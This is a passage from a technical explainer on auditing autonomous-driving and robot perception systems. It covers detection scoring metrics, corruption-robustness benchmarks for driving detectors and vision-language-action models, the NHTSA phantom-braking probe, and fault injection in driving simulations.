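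3. Lower the confidence level step by step. Recall rises, because the detector reports more objects, and precision usually falls, because more of them are phantoms.
4. Plot precision against recall. Average precision is the area under the curve, so a perfect detector scores 100%.

The score gives every object the same weight, so missing a parked car at the far end of a side street affects it as much as missing a cyclist just ahead. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises the score for ignoring an object's type and speed.

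The overlap test also scores position errors the same in either direction. If a detector places a 10-metre truck one metre too far away, the box still overlaps by 9/11, or 82%, and counts as correct. A box one metre too close gets the same score, although only the first error leaves less room to brake than the planner calculated. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) makes this point and proposes training detectors to avoid errors in the dangerous direction. A given position error is more likely to fail the test when the object is small. For a pedestrian half a metre deep, a box 20 centimetres off overlaps by only 43%. This is below even the 50% threshold common for pedestrians, so it counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false detection, though it would rarely change what a planner does.

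### Scores that weigh the consequences

One alternative is to ask how much an error changes the plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network on recorded drives to predict where a car will go over the next four seconds or so, given a map and a list of objects. It divides the surroundings into squares of 30 centimetres and gives each a probability. They ran it once with the real objects, which gives probabilities p, and once with the detector's list, which gives q. For each moment in the prediction, they calculated the divergence

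Σ p log(p/q)

over all squares, then added up the moments. A perfect detector scores zero.

In a simplified case, the planner can only drive on or stop. Given the real objects, it assigns a probability of 90% to driving on and 10% to stopping. A phantom object just ahead reverses these probabilities, and the divergence is 1.76. A phantom in a car park changes them to 89% and 11%, and the divergence is 0.0005. However, the divergence measures how much the plan changed, not whether the change was dangerous. A missed pedestrian that lowers the probability of stopping from 90% to 10% also scores 1.76.

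Philion and colleagues showed people pairs of flawed detections that their measure and a standard score ranked differently by danger. In 79% of 730 answers, people agreed with the new measure's ranking, though some comments suggested that not everyone had understood the task. The scores also depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores from different planners are not comparable, so a developer's score means little to an auditor who doesn't know which planner produced it.

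It is also unclear whether planner-based scores predict crashes better than average precision does. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car and counted collisions. The number of collisions had a correlation of 0.90 with average precision, but only 0.77 with the average shift in the planned path, a simpler planner-based measure than Philion's. The correlation was highest, at 0.96, for a version of average precision that gave nearby objects more weight.

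This is good evidence that average precision can rank detectors, at least with the one planner tested, but weaker evidence that it can set a pass mark. Eight of the 16 detectors were half-trained versions of the other eight, so some were probably worse at everything, and almost any score would reflect that. Auditors worry more about a generally good detector that misses cyclists.

Volk and colleagues designed their safety score for such cases. For a detector without tracking, it starts from the mean of two numbers: the average overlap of the correct boxes, and 1 − (misses + phantoms)/(real objects). Three adjustments can then lower it:

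1. A badly fitting box can lose its whole overlap score if the object is close, but only half at the edge of the evaluated range.
2. The method predicts everyone's movements for 1.1 times the car's braking time. If a missed object would come within a set safety distance, the method estimates the impact and multiplies the score for that frame by 0.9 (almost no effect), 0.75 (minor injuries), 0.5 (serious injuries) or 0 (probably fatal). The worst miss in the frame counts.
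3. The car gets full marks for time if it detects objects within 0.1 seconds of their entering the safety distance, and none if this takes as long as braking to a stop.

In one street scene, a detector found five of nine road users and reported none that weren't there, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. One of the four it missed was a cyclist on a collision course, which Volk and colleagues had created by raising the speeds, and the safety score was 0. If the detector had found the cyclist and missed a harmless car instead, its precision and recall would have been the same. Detectors can also rank differently on the safety score than on average precision. On real street recordings, the detector Faster R-CNN beat YOLOv3 in average precision, 64% to 51%, but had a slightly lower safety score, 0.46 against 0.48.

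The score still has serious problems as a pass mark. On a simulated country road, one detector found 14% of the objects and scored 0.79, or "very good", because the object it kept missing was far away. That rating may be fair, but the published formulas allow at most (0.14 + 1)/2 = 0.57 for this result. The calculation must have left out irrelevant objects in a way the formulas don't show. The multipliers come from dividing the 0-to-1 range into steps and have no basis in injury data. A short fatal error can also have little effect on the average. If every frame of a 30-second recording scores 0.9 except for one second of zeros, the mean is 0.87, which the scale still labels "excellent".

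### Missed objects against phantoms

Volk's collision multiplier applies only to missed objects, but a phantom can also cause harm if the car brakes for it. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, give the two errors separate scores in physical units. Both start from the stopping formula, rearranged to give the braking the car would need:

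b = v²/(2(R − vt)),

where v is now the closing speed and R the distance to the object. For a missed object, the score is the highest b during the miss, with an extra term if the object itself is speeding up or braking. For a phantom, it is the average b multiplied by how long the phantom lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose for no reason. One phantom, about 20 metres ahead, lasted 19 seconds. It never demanded more than gentle braking, at most 1.6 m/s², but the total came to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

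The table shows how three perception systems performed on cars in nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. A miss is critical if it requires braking of at least 4 m/s², and a phantom is critical if it reduces the vehicle's speed by at least 2.5 m/s.

| | AB3DMOT (lidar) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (lidar and camera) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cars | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| Critical misses | 696 | 764 | 919 |
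| Phantom cars | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Critical phantoms | 4,816 | 3,468 | 454 |
| Total speed lost to phantoms | 60,242 m/s | 39,955 m/s | 4,723 m/s |

BEVFusion reported less than a tenth as many phantoms as either lidar system but had more critical misses than either. This is partly because Kaul and colleagues used the same confidence cutoff for all three, which can discard more detections from one system than from another. CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but they slowed the vehicle less in total. On a second dataset, the order of those two systems was reversed.

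The counts of critical misses are far too high. The check for possible collisions ignored lanes, so about 90% of the missed cars it marked as critical were not in the vehicle's path. A stricter check kept only about 2% of the misses. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find errors worth a closer look, but advise against using them for certification.

How many phantom detections are acceptable is partly a judgment about people, and a US investigation into Tesla braking is one example of how a regulator made it. NHTSA opened the investigation, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), after receiving 354 complaints in nine months that Teslas had braked for no reason. It announced on 2 July 2026 that it had closed the investigation, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). By then there were about 25,900 reported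 incidents, most from Tesla's records, and no crashes.

Tesla drivers typically reported that their cars lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. On Kaul's scale, a loss of that size (4.5 to 8.9 m/s) is critical or worse, but NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) rated the demonstrated hazard as low. The cars had stayed in their lanes, the gap to the car behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022.

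The argument about the gap holds for most traffic. If a car loses 8.9 m/s and the driver behind brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres. At 30 m/s, a driver two seconds behind starts with a gap of 60 metres, but a tailgater half a second behind starts with 15.

NHTSA's decision to close the case is a poor precedent for driverless cars, though. Drivers usually ended the braking by pressing the accelerator, and an empty robotaxi has nobody to do that. Complaints are also a rough measure. NHTSA noted that they rose with recalls and media coverage, and owners may stop reporting a problem they are used to. The agency added that closing the case did not mean there was no defect. Some of Tesla's data also matched its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, so anyone who removes a sensor should remeasure both phantoms and misses. In the same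 summer, NHTSA was still pressing Tesla for documents about crashes in poor visibility, in which the software had missed real vehicles. The agency seems to tolerate phantoms more readily than misses when a driver is at the wheel.

### How pass criteria go wrong

A high overall detection rate can hide a dangerous weakness when most of the test data is easy. If a detector finds 99% of pedestrians in clear weather and 40% in fog, and 5% of the pedestrians in the test set are in fog, it finds 96% overall. Auditors can catch this weakness by setting a separate pass threshold for each condition. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) fills a small audit set with risky cases, such as pedestrians who are far away or partly hidden. The result is a poor measure of average performance, but the auditor sees more of the failures that matter for the same amount of work.

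If developers try 50 confidence thresholds on the test data and report the best, it may have passed by luck. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) chose thresholds on one part of their lidar data and tested them on another, which they had not done in an earlier paper. Their criterion limited the average share of wrong detections among those the system accepted.

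A threshold chosen this way can still fail when conditions change. When Patel and Jung counted every frame as independent evidence, some thresholds no longer met their limit after a shift from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain. In rain, a standard measure of how well the detector's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections had not fallen, so it would not have revealed the problem. But frames from the same drive resemble one another. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither of two widely used datasets was large enough to show that any threshold met its limit.

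Some thresholds still kept false detections within the limit after the change, but they also rejected most of the correct detections. A detector that reports nothing would pass this limit because it makes no false detections. Any limit on false detections therefore needs to be paired with a limit on missed objects, measured at the same threshold.

Many criteria also limit only the average miss rate, which allows long runs of misses, as the tracking example showed. The stopping calculation gives a limit for the longest run. In the fog example, the truck comes within lidar range at 61 metres, and a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 43 metres to stop. The car covers the remaining 18 metres in 0.9 seconds, so it can miss the truck for at most 0.9 seconds and still stop in time. At 24 m/s, it must detect the truck as soon as it comes within range.

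## Testing learned models on corrupted recordings

Once the pass criteria are set, the cheapest test is to take recorded sensor data, damage it by a known amount and measure how much worse the system performs. Researchers call the damage a corruption. The test needs no car, track or bad weather, and the original labels still show where every truck and pedestrian was.

### The procedure

A typical test has five steps:

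1. Choose the corruptions, ideally from the list of failures that could occur in the operational design domain.
2. Give each one several severity levels, such as fog with a visibility of 800, 400 and 200 metres.
3. Score the system on the clean recording.
4. Score it again at every level, with nothing else changed.
5. Repeat random corruptions with several random seeds, because it matters which frames go missing and where the snowflakes fall.

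Severity levels are most useful when they correspond to something measurable, like visibility. Names such as "moderate" can mislead. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) calls a camera failure moderate when four of a car's six cameras stop working.

The usual summary is retained performance, the average score under corruption divided by the clean score. With three levels it is

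(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / (3 × s₀),

where s₀ is the clean score. Suppose detector A scores 80% on clean data and 72%, 60% and 36% in three levels of fog. It retains 168/240, or 70%. Detector B scores 50% on clean data and 48%, 43% and 35% in fog, so it retains 84%. B looks more robust, but A is better at every level.

Another measure, corruption error, compares the detectors directly. It adds up each detector's shortfall from 100% at the three levels, which gives 174 points for B and 132 for A. B's corruption error relative to A is 174/132, or 132%. Neither formula shows that A loses more than half its score in the thickest fog. If the domain includes that fog, A has to meet the pass criterion with the 36% it scores there.

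Xie and colleagues report a real case of this kind. On clean data, the camera-based detector Sparse4D scored 0.54, and an older one, DETR3D, scored 0.42. Under corruption, Sparse4D retained 55% of its score and DETR3D 71%, so both averaged 0.30.

### Camera, lidar and fused detectors

The best-known test suites for driving date from 2023 and 2024, and most of the detectors tested on them are now old. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applied up to 27 corruptions, at five levels of severity, to public recordings. The corruptions cover weather, sensor noise, movement, deformed objects and misalignment between sensors. The table shows average precision for three detectors on one of the resulting suites, nuScenes-C.

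| Corruption | BEVFormer (camera) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Fog | 32.8% | 43.8% | 54.1% |
| Snow | 5.7% | 55.9% | 62.8% |
| Random noise in camera images | 15.0% | Not affected | 64.4% |
| Lidar sees only part of the surroundings | Not affected | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Lidar scans wrongly corrected for the car's own movement | Not affected | 11.0% | 27.6% |

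The fused detector scored highest in every row, and camera noise barely affected it. But fog affects both of its sensors, and in fog it kept 79% of its clean score, the same share as the camera-only detector.

On KITTI-C, the other main suite, adding a camera made fog more harmful. Focals Conv, which combines camera and lidar data, fell from 86% to 45% on cars, while PV-RCNN, which uses only lidar, fell from 84% to 79%. Dong and colleagues suspect that detectors handled bad weather better on nuScenes because its training data includes some bad weather.

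PV-RCNN's good result in fog also applies only to cars. For pedestrians, its average precision fell from 54% to less than 1%. In simulated snow, its score fell by more than a third for cars but hardly at all for pedestrians. This reversal is odd enough that an auditor should check the simulation before drawing conclusions about real snow.

The middle fog level in these suites has an extinction coefficient of 0.02 per metre, almost the same as in the earlier calculation, in which fog cut a lidar's range from 200 metres to 61. The detector's average score over cars at all distances doesn't show whether it would find a stopped truck 43 metres ahead, the distance a car needs to stop from 20 m/s. An auditor can check this by scoring each distance band separately on the same data.

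RoboBEV, a test suite by Xie and colleagues, applies eight corruptions to camera images and also tests whether a fused detector still works with one sensor. With every camera image blacked out, BEVFusion's average precision fell only from 69% to 62%. With all lidar points removed except those in a 90-degree sector ahead, it fell to 8%. A version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone scored 36%, so the images contained useful information that the fused model had not learned to use without full lidar data. If a developer describes the cameras as a backup for the lidar, the auditor should ask for this test.

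*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested 34 lidar models on eight corruptions, including wet ground, missing beams and interference from other lidars. Here too, averages hid large differences. CPGNet, which labels every lidar point, had errors averaging 107% of an older model's, but ranging from 61% for motion blur to 196% for interference. Detectors trained on data from 64-beam lidars were also more sensitive to snow and motion blur than those trained on sparser data, so a result may not carry over to a car with a different lidar.

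Researchers still use these suites. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports a fused detector that averaged 63.1% under the nuScenes-C corruptions, 6.7 points below its clean score. It retained about 90% of that clean score, only slightly more than the 89% BEVFusion retained in 2023. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses the same 27 corruptions. Developers have had more than three years to tune their detectors to these corruptions, so a good score on the suites is weaker evidence of robustness than it was in 2023.

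*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests models that plan a path directly. It measures how far the planned path moves from the recorded one and how often it leads to a collision under darkness, brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur. UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end models without a language component, kept their paths close to the recorded ones but did badly on the collision measures. Auditors need both measures because a small average shift can still make the car hit another vehicle. Models with a language component did better on collisions. Two of them, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, were weaker than the others, perhaps because they reason in several steps and an early misreading affects the later ones.

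### Robot controllers

Researchers test robot arms in simulation because each new image depends on how the arm has just moved, and a recording can't change in response. They corrupt the images or change the scene while the simulated robot carries out its task. The score is the share of tasks it completes.

Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many vision-language-action models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven things about these tasks, one at a time, and tested ten models, some of them variants of one another. On the unchanged tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97% of the time and π0 94%. The table gives the drop in success rate in percentage points.

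| Change | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 37 | 78 |
| Robot's starting position | 60 | 60 | 88 |
| Sensor noise | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Object layout | 30 | 20 | 24 |
| Lighting | 30 | 11 | 15 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| Background textures | 23 | 5 | 16 |

When the camera viewpoint changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 60% of the time with a second camera on the robot's wrist and 17% of the time without it. But the test moved only the external camera, so the model with two cameras always had one undisturbed view.

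The viewpoint result also combines very different changes. Some variants turn the camera by 2 degrees, about what a knock might do, while others move it up to 75 degrees around the table or double its distance. An auditor deciding how firmly to mount a camera needs the success rate at each angle. The benchmark's five difficulty levels don't provide this, because Fei and colleagues set them by how often four models failed, not by the size of the change. In *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), which tests 268 separate settings, the average robustness score of two models under a changed starting position ranged from 13.6 to 89.0 depending on the setting.

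Newer models handle changes in appearance well but often still fail when the geometry changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that lost less than two points each from changes in lighting, background and noise, but 21 from changes in layout and 79 from changes in camera position. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98% success under changed lighting and 70% under changed viewpoints. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds 96% of the time with changed starting positions, but 61% with a moved camera and 58% with a changed layout.

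A model's rank on clean tasks poorly predicts its rank under corruption. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the most robust of six models ranked below several others on the clean tasks. Among the seven models in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), AVA-VLA succeeded slightly more often than CogACT on clean tasks (95% versus 94%) but less often under corruption (50% versus 58%). Blocking the view did the most harm, leaving the models with an average of 33% of their clean success rate. They retained 48% when their movements took effect late, a fault that tests using only corrupted images do not cover.

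Real faults can also occur together. If a robot retains 80% of its success with a moved camera and 70% with noisy images, it should retain 56% with both if the effects are independent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each pair, and found that the model consistently did worse than this calculation predicts. Testing each fault separately therefore overestimates how well a robot performs when several occur at once.

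### High scores that mean little

A model can appear robust to a damaged input because it never used that input. OpenVLA-OFT performed almost as well when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, so they removed the instructions, and on one group of tasks the model still did about as well as before. When they asked for a different object on the same table, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot often still went for the original object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly attributes scores above 90% on the original tasks largely to memorised movements.

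The remedy is a control test that the model should fail. When Fei and colleagues made all camera images black, success fell to almost zero, so the models were using their cameras for something. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) includes such controls in its benchmark. High success counts as good when a camera image is out of date, but as ambiguous when, for example, two cameras show contradictory scenes, since the model may be relying on memory. If a robot still picks up a cup when the images no longer show where the cup is, its success under mild blur is weak evidence about its vision.

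Training a model on the same kinds of corruption used in the test also inflates its score. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 examples with changes similar to the test's, and its success rate under changed viewpoints rose from 56% to 93%. That improvement is real if the robot will meet the same kinds of change. But the success rate from changed starting positions rose only from 22% to 30%, so the training did not make the model robust in general. *StableVLA* (2026) warns that models trained this way often memorise particular noise patterns and fail on new ones.

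According to *DIVA* (2026), the official LIBERO-Plus rules avoid the problem by allowing training only on the unchanged tasks. Developers of real products have good reason to train on corrupted data, so an auditor can't simply forbid it. The auditor can instead ask which corruptions were in the training data and test with others that the developer has not seen.

Small differences in success rate between models are often due to chance. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the LIBERO-PRO protocol, in which each success rate comes from 200 runs. At a true rate of 50%, chance alone can move the measured rate by about seven percentage points in either direction. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 200 runs cover only ten tasks.

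*Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that models with similar success rates under the same corruption moved very differently, as measured by smoothness, efficiency and use of the gripper. A robot that finishes the task with sudden jerks gets full marks on most benchmarks, even though it is unsafe to stand near.

### Simulated weather and real weather

All these scores depend on how realistic the corruption is, and simulations of the same weather differ so widely that a developer's choice of software could decide whether a system passes a test. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied four simulations of snow to one lidar recording. Averaged over severity levels, 96%, 89%, 43% and 35% of the original detections remained. With three simulations of fog, 95%, 88% and 77% remained.

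Dong and colleagues compared their simulated rain with rainy recordings from the same dataset. The lidar detector CenterPoint scored about the same in both, 56% and 54%. The camera detector BEVFormer scored 25% in simulated rain but 44% in real rain, slightly better than on sunny days. Either the simulation degraded the camera images too much or the real rain was light. Detectors that did well in simulated rain also tended to do well in real rain, which supports using the simulation to compare detectors but not to predict their scores on the road.

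Recordings from different days can differ in more than the weather. CenterPoint scored 57% by day and 31% at night, although a lidar doesn't need daylight, so the night recordings must differ in some other way, such as which objects are on the road. To isolate the effect of bad weather, someone has to record the same scene with and without it, as the UK researchers did with their fixed targets.

Xie and colleagues checked the realism of their images partly by looking at the distribution of pixel values. This is a weak check because their motion blur hardly changed that distribution but cut DETR3D's score by 37%.

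Many simulations also treat each frame separately, which tends to produce scattered errors that a tracker can smooth out. A realistic test has to keep mud in the same place for the whole sequence and score how long each object goes undetected. It also has to reproduce slow effects, such as sensors recovering after heavy rain.

Despite these faults, simulated corruptions resemble real ones closely enough that training on them can help a model. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a steering model on simulated corruptions, then tested it on a real street with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare and wet roads. It handled these conditions better than the original model and drove as well as the original in normal conditions. They made only three runs per condition, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

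### The same corruptions on a real car

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested whether results from recordings predict what a car does. They collected 72 corruptions and first applied them to a two-minute recording. They then applied those that ran fast enough to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat, which drove at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars. They tested two driving systems, a small network that steered from camera images and a system that grouped lidar points into objects and planned a path around them.

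For the camera, the table gives the average squared change in steering angle on the recording. For the lidar, it gives the share of detections that remained.

| Corruption | Result on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops (camera) | 0.80 | Finished at the highest severity |
| JPEG compression (camera) | 0.35 | Oversteered at the three highest of five levels |
| High-pass filter (camera) | 0.10 | Collision at the highest level, near the end |
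| Fewer lidar points, one method | 74% | Finished at the highest severity |
| Fewer lidar points, another method | 97% | Collision at two of three levels |
| Impulse noise (lidar) | 96% | Failed at all three levels |

The recorded test got the order wrong for both sensors. One reason is that a recording always follows the original car's path. If the model steers slightly too far left, the next image still comes from that path, whereas on the road it would come from further left and the errors can add up. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) makes the same point about robot arms, where small early errors can ruin a long task.

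Another reason is flicker. In the lidar runs that did not fail, the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within five metres. But parked cars briefly dropped out of its detections during the real drives, and Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that this kept the planner from settling on a stable path. A brief gap in detection could also be enough to cause a collision.

The mismatch may be smaller for other cars. The steering network was much simpler than current driving models, and the lidar system did not use learned detection. Most combinations of corruption and severity also seem to have been run only once on the road, so some of the mismatch may be due to chance. Still, an auditor who uses recorded tests to decide what to try on a real car should include some corruptions that did little harm on the recording. Otherwise the auditor would skip cases like the high-pass filter and the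 impulse noise.

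## Injecting faults in simulation

Unlike a recorded drive, a simulation responds to what the car does, so it can show a small steering error growing into a crash. Simulated crashes also cause no injuries or damage, so an auditor can hide the same pedestrian from a car thousands of times. Engineers call this technique fault injection, which means introducing an error at a chosen point in the system and watching what the system does.

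### Where to put the error

In the example of the truck in fog, the lidar's range has dropped to 61 metres. To inject this fault into the raw sensor signal, the simulator generates lidar points for the whole scene, weakens them as fog would, and passes them to the car's own perception software. This method tests the most software, because the detector, sensor fusion and tracking can all correct the error. But the result is only as good as the simulated sensor data, which also takes a lot of computation to generate. According to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), rendering and processing images makes a simulation take about ten times as much computation.

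Injecting faults at the perception output takes much less work. The auditor keeps the truck off the object list until it is 61 metres away and checks whether the planner stops the car in time, which should be possible from 20 m/s but not from 30 m/s. The same test works on cars with different sensors. It shows how the car responds when the truck is missing from the list, but not whether fog would cause that, or how often. It also needs an object list, so injecting faults into the raw signal is usually better for a pure end-to-end model.

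Testers can also inject faults inside the software or the computer, for example by flipping a bit in a processor or changing a weight in a neural network. This is useful for studying damaged hardware. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues injected 2,400 random bit errors into the graphics processor running Nvidia's driving software. About 1.9% of them changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang. None made the simulated car unsafe, although the team assumed that backup systems would handle the crashes and hangs.

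An auditor with full access can combine these methods by first injecting errors at the perception output, which takes little compute, to find which ones are dangerous. The auditor can then run a smaller number of tests on the raw signal to check whether a realistic fault produces those errors.

### Planning the runs

Each test needs fault-free runs for comparison, because a simulated car sometimes crashes without any fault. Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Kayotee* that a simulation in which the car and its software react to each other does not repeat exactly, so one fault-free run isn't enough. Their tool therefore counts a fault as having an effect only if some value leaves the range seen in the fault-free runs, or if the software crashes or hangs. They tested it on Nvidia's proprietary software and published no numerical results.

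The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. In one example from the 2019 tests with Nvidia's and Baidu's software, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s when another car cuts in. The safety margin (the free distance ahead minus the stopping distance) falls from 20 metres to 2. If a fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, the car crashes. If the same fault came before the other car cut in, the car would probably have room to recover.

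Duration matters for the same reason. In another run, Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle for 30 consecutive frames, about four seconds. The car sped up, then braked until it had made up for the error. When they injected 30 such errors in a different run, the car had too little time to stop.

The auditor also has to decide what to measure. In *AVFI*, an early tool from 2018, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues measured the share of trips completed, traffic violations per kilometre, accidents per kilometre, and the time from a fault to the first violation. This last measure is particularly useful because it shows how long the car has to notice a fault and react. The tool could inject faults into sensor data, hardware, timing and neural networks. In its first tests, violations rose significantly when commands reached the car up to two seconds late.

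Finally, auditors need enough runs. Fifty are enough to expose a fault that causes a crash one time in five, but auditors could easily miss a fault that triples a small risk. If a car crashes in 1.3% of fault-free runs and a fault raises this to 3.9%, the chance of seeing no crash in 50 runs with the fault is 0.961⁵⁰, or about 14%.

### Six errors at one intersection

Nascimento and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, injecting errors between perception and control. Their simulated car starts 250 metres from an intersection without traffic lights. Five cars with right of way approach from the left and accelerate to 54 km/h. The simulated car's simple controller predicts when the intersection will be free and adjusts the throttle and brake to pass through a gap.

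The team combined six types of error with different settings, probabilities and durations to create 200 conditions, and ran each about 50 times. After removing invalid runs, they had 9,661 runs with injection switched on and 8,695 without. Both groups included ordinary sensor noise.

They reported the effect on collisions as odds ratios. The odds of a crash are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability. The odds, calculated from the published statistics, were about 0.013 without injection, or one crash for every 77 crash-free runs. Injection multiplied the odds by 3.09, to about 0.040, so crashes rose from about 1.3% of runs to 3.9%. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities here only because crashes are rare. If half the runs without injection had ended in a crash, the same odds ratio would have meant crashes in 76% of runs with injection.

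| Error | What the controller received | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Change in mean minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing car missing | 5.20 (3.91 to 6.88) | −1.42 m |
| Blind region | All cars missing in a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 (3.69 to 6.54) | −1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 (1.94 to 3.27) | −1.72 m |
| Phantom | A car that doesn't exist | 2.23 (1.53 to 3.17) | −1.60 m |
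| Latency | Positions 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 (1.11 to 2.81) | −1.11 m |
| Linear drift | Distances wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (0.68 to 2.74) | −1.52 m |

The effect of linear drift on collisions was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that linear drift is harmless. The interval includes collision odds almost three times as high as without injection. Linear drift was also tested in only about 500 runs, compared with about 4,000 for angular drift.

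Behind these averages, the effects varied widely between settings. Rotating all positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Hiding the first crossing car, or adding a phantom in its place, multiplied the odds by about six. Doing the same with the third car cut them to a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout of the scene, including the direction and speed of the traffic. If the traffic had come from the right, rotating positions to the left might have raised the odds instead.

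These odds ratios therefore can't be applied to other roads. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found in its model that the same rate of perception failures did more harm in fast driving between intersections than at them, but at low speed it did more harm at intersections.

Collisions also depended on how often an error occurred. Half the conditions used permanent errors, where the simulator set once per run whether the error would be present throughout. The other half used intermittent errors, where the simulator set this again in every control cycle, which lasted 14.5 milliseconds on average. Error probabilities of 1% and 5% had no significant effect on collisions, while a probability of 50% multiplied the odds of a collision by 8.53. Permanent errors multiplied the odds by 3.86 and intermittent errors by 2.34.

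The figure for permanent errors understates their danger. The five error probabilities used (1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%) average 18%, so about 82% of the "permanent error" runs contained no error. If those runs crashed as often as the fault-free ones, about one in five runs with an error ended in a crash.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the distance results. The mean minimum distance to another car fell from 8.62 metres to 7.02 with injection switched on, and by 1.73 metres with permanent errors. If only 18% of the runs produced that drop, the car must have come 9.5 metres closer on average in those runs, which is impossible from a starting value of 8.62 metres. Something other than the errors probably differed between the two groups of runs. It could also have affected the collision results, but those stay near the fault-free level when errors are rare. The team did not report how many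 errors were active and recommends that future studies do so.

The controller was also deliberately simple. A commercial car's tracking would probably bridge many gaps of 14.5 milliseconds, so even the ranking of the six errors could differ in such a car.

### Errors learned from a real detector

Nascimento and colleagues chose their error rates by hand. A perception error model instead learns from data what errors a real perception system makes, then generates the same kinds of errors in a simulator. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed using such models to avoid simulating sensor signals.

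*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) built a perception error model by running the perception software of Baidu's Apollo on 1,000 recorded scenes and comparing its output with the labels. It divided the area around the car into zones and distinguished four levels of occlusion. For each combination of zone and occlusion level, it estimated the error in the reported positions, the probability that a detected object stays detected in the next step, and the probability that a missed object reappears.

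These two probabilities let the model reproduce long runs of misses, which an average detection rate does not show. For example, if a missed car has a 20% chance of being detected again in each frame, the average gap lasts five frames, or half a second at ten frames per second.

Piazzoni and colleagues built models for a front camera alone, for lidar alone, and for camera, lidar and radar together. They ran each one 500 times in three scenarios: a pedestrian stepping into the road, a slow car ahead, and both together. The camera-only car came within a metre of the obstacle in 99% of runs with the pedestrian, 62% with the slow car and 59% with both, while the other two never did. In the pedestrian scenario, the camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the other setups but misjudged their position, so a test that only counted detections would have missed the problem. The software is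 old, so the result isn't evidence about today's camera-only cars.

The way the model was built limits what it can reproduce. Piazzoni and colleagues counted an object as detected if the software reported one within ten metres, which is a loose threshold for a pedestrian. The labels came only twice per second, so many shorter gaps in detection went unrecorded. The model also starts from real objects and determines whether the car detects them, so it never produces phantom objects.

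### Searching for the dangerous faults

Most faults injected at random are harmless. For Apollo, Jha and colleagues defined 41 single faults, such as removing an obstacle or setting the throttle to its maximum. Injecting each fault at each of a scenario's 2,400 frames would require 98,400 runs, which would take 615 days at nine minutes per run.

The DriveFI tool narrows the list of faults before simulating any of them. It records a fault-free run and trains a statistical model of how the parts of the driving system affect one another. For each frame and each fault, it predicts the car's next speed, position and direction, and recalculates the safety margin. It keeps only the faults predicted to reduce a positive margin to zero or less.

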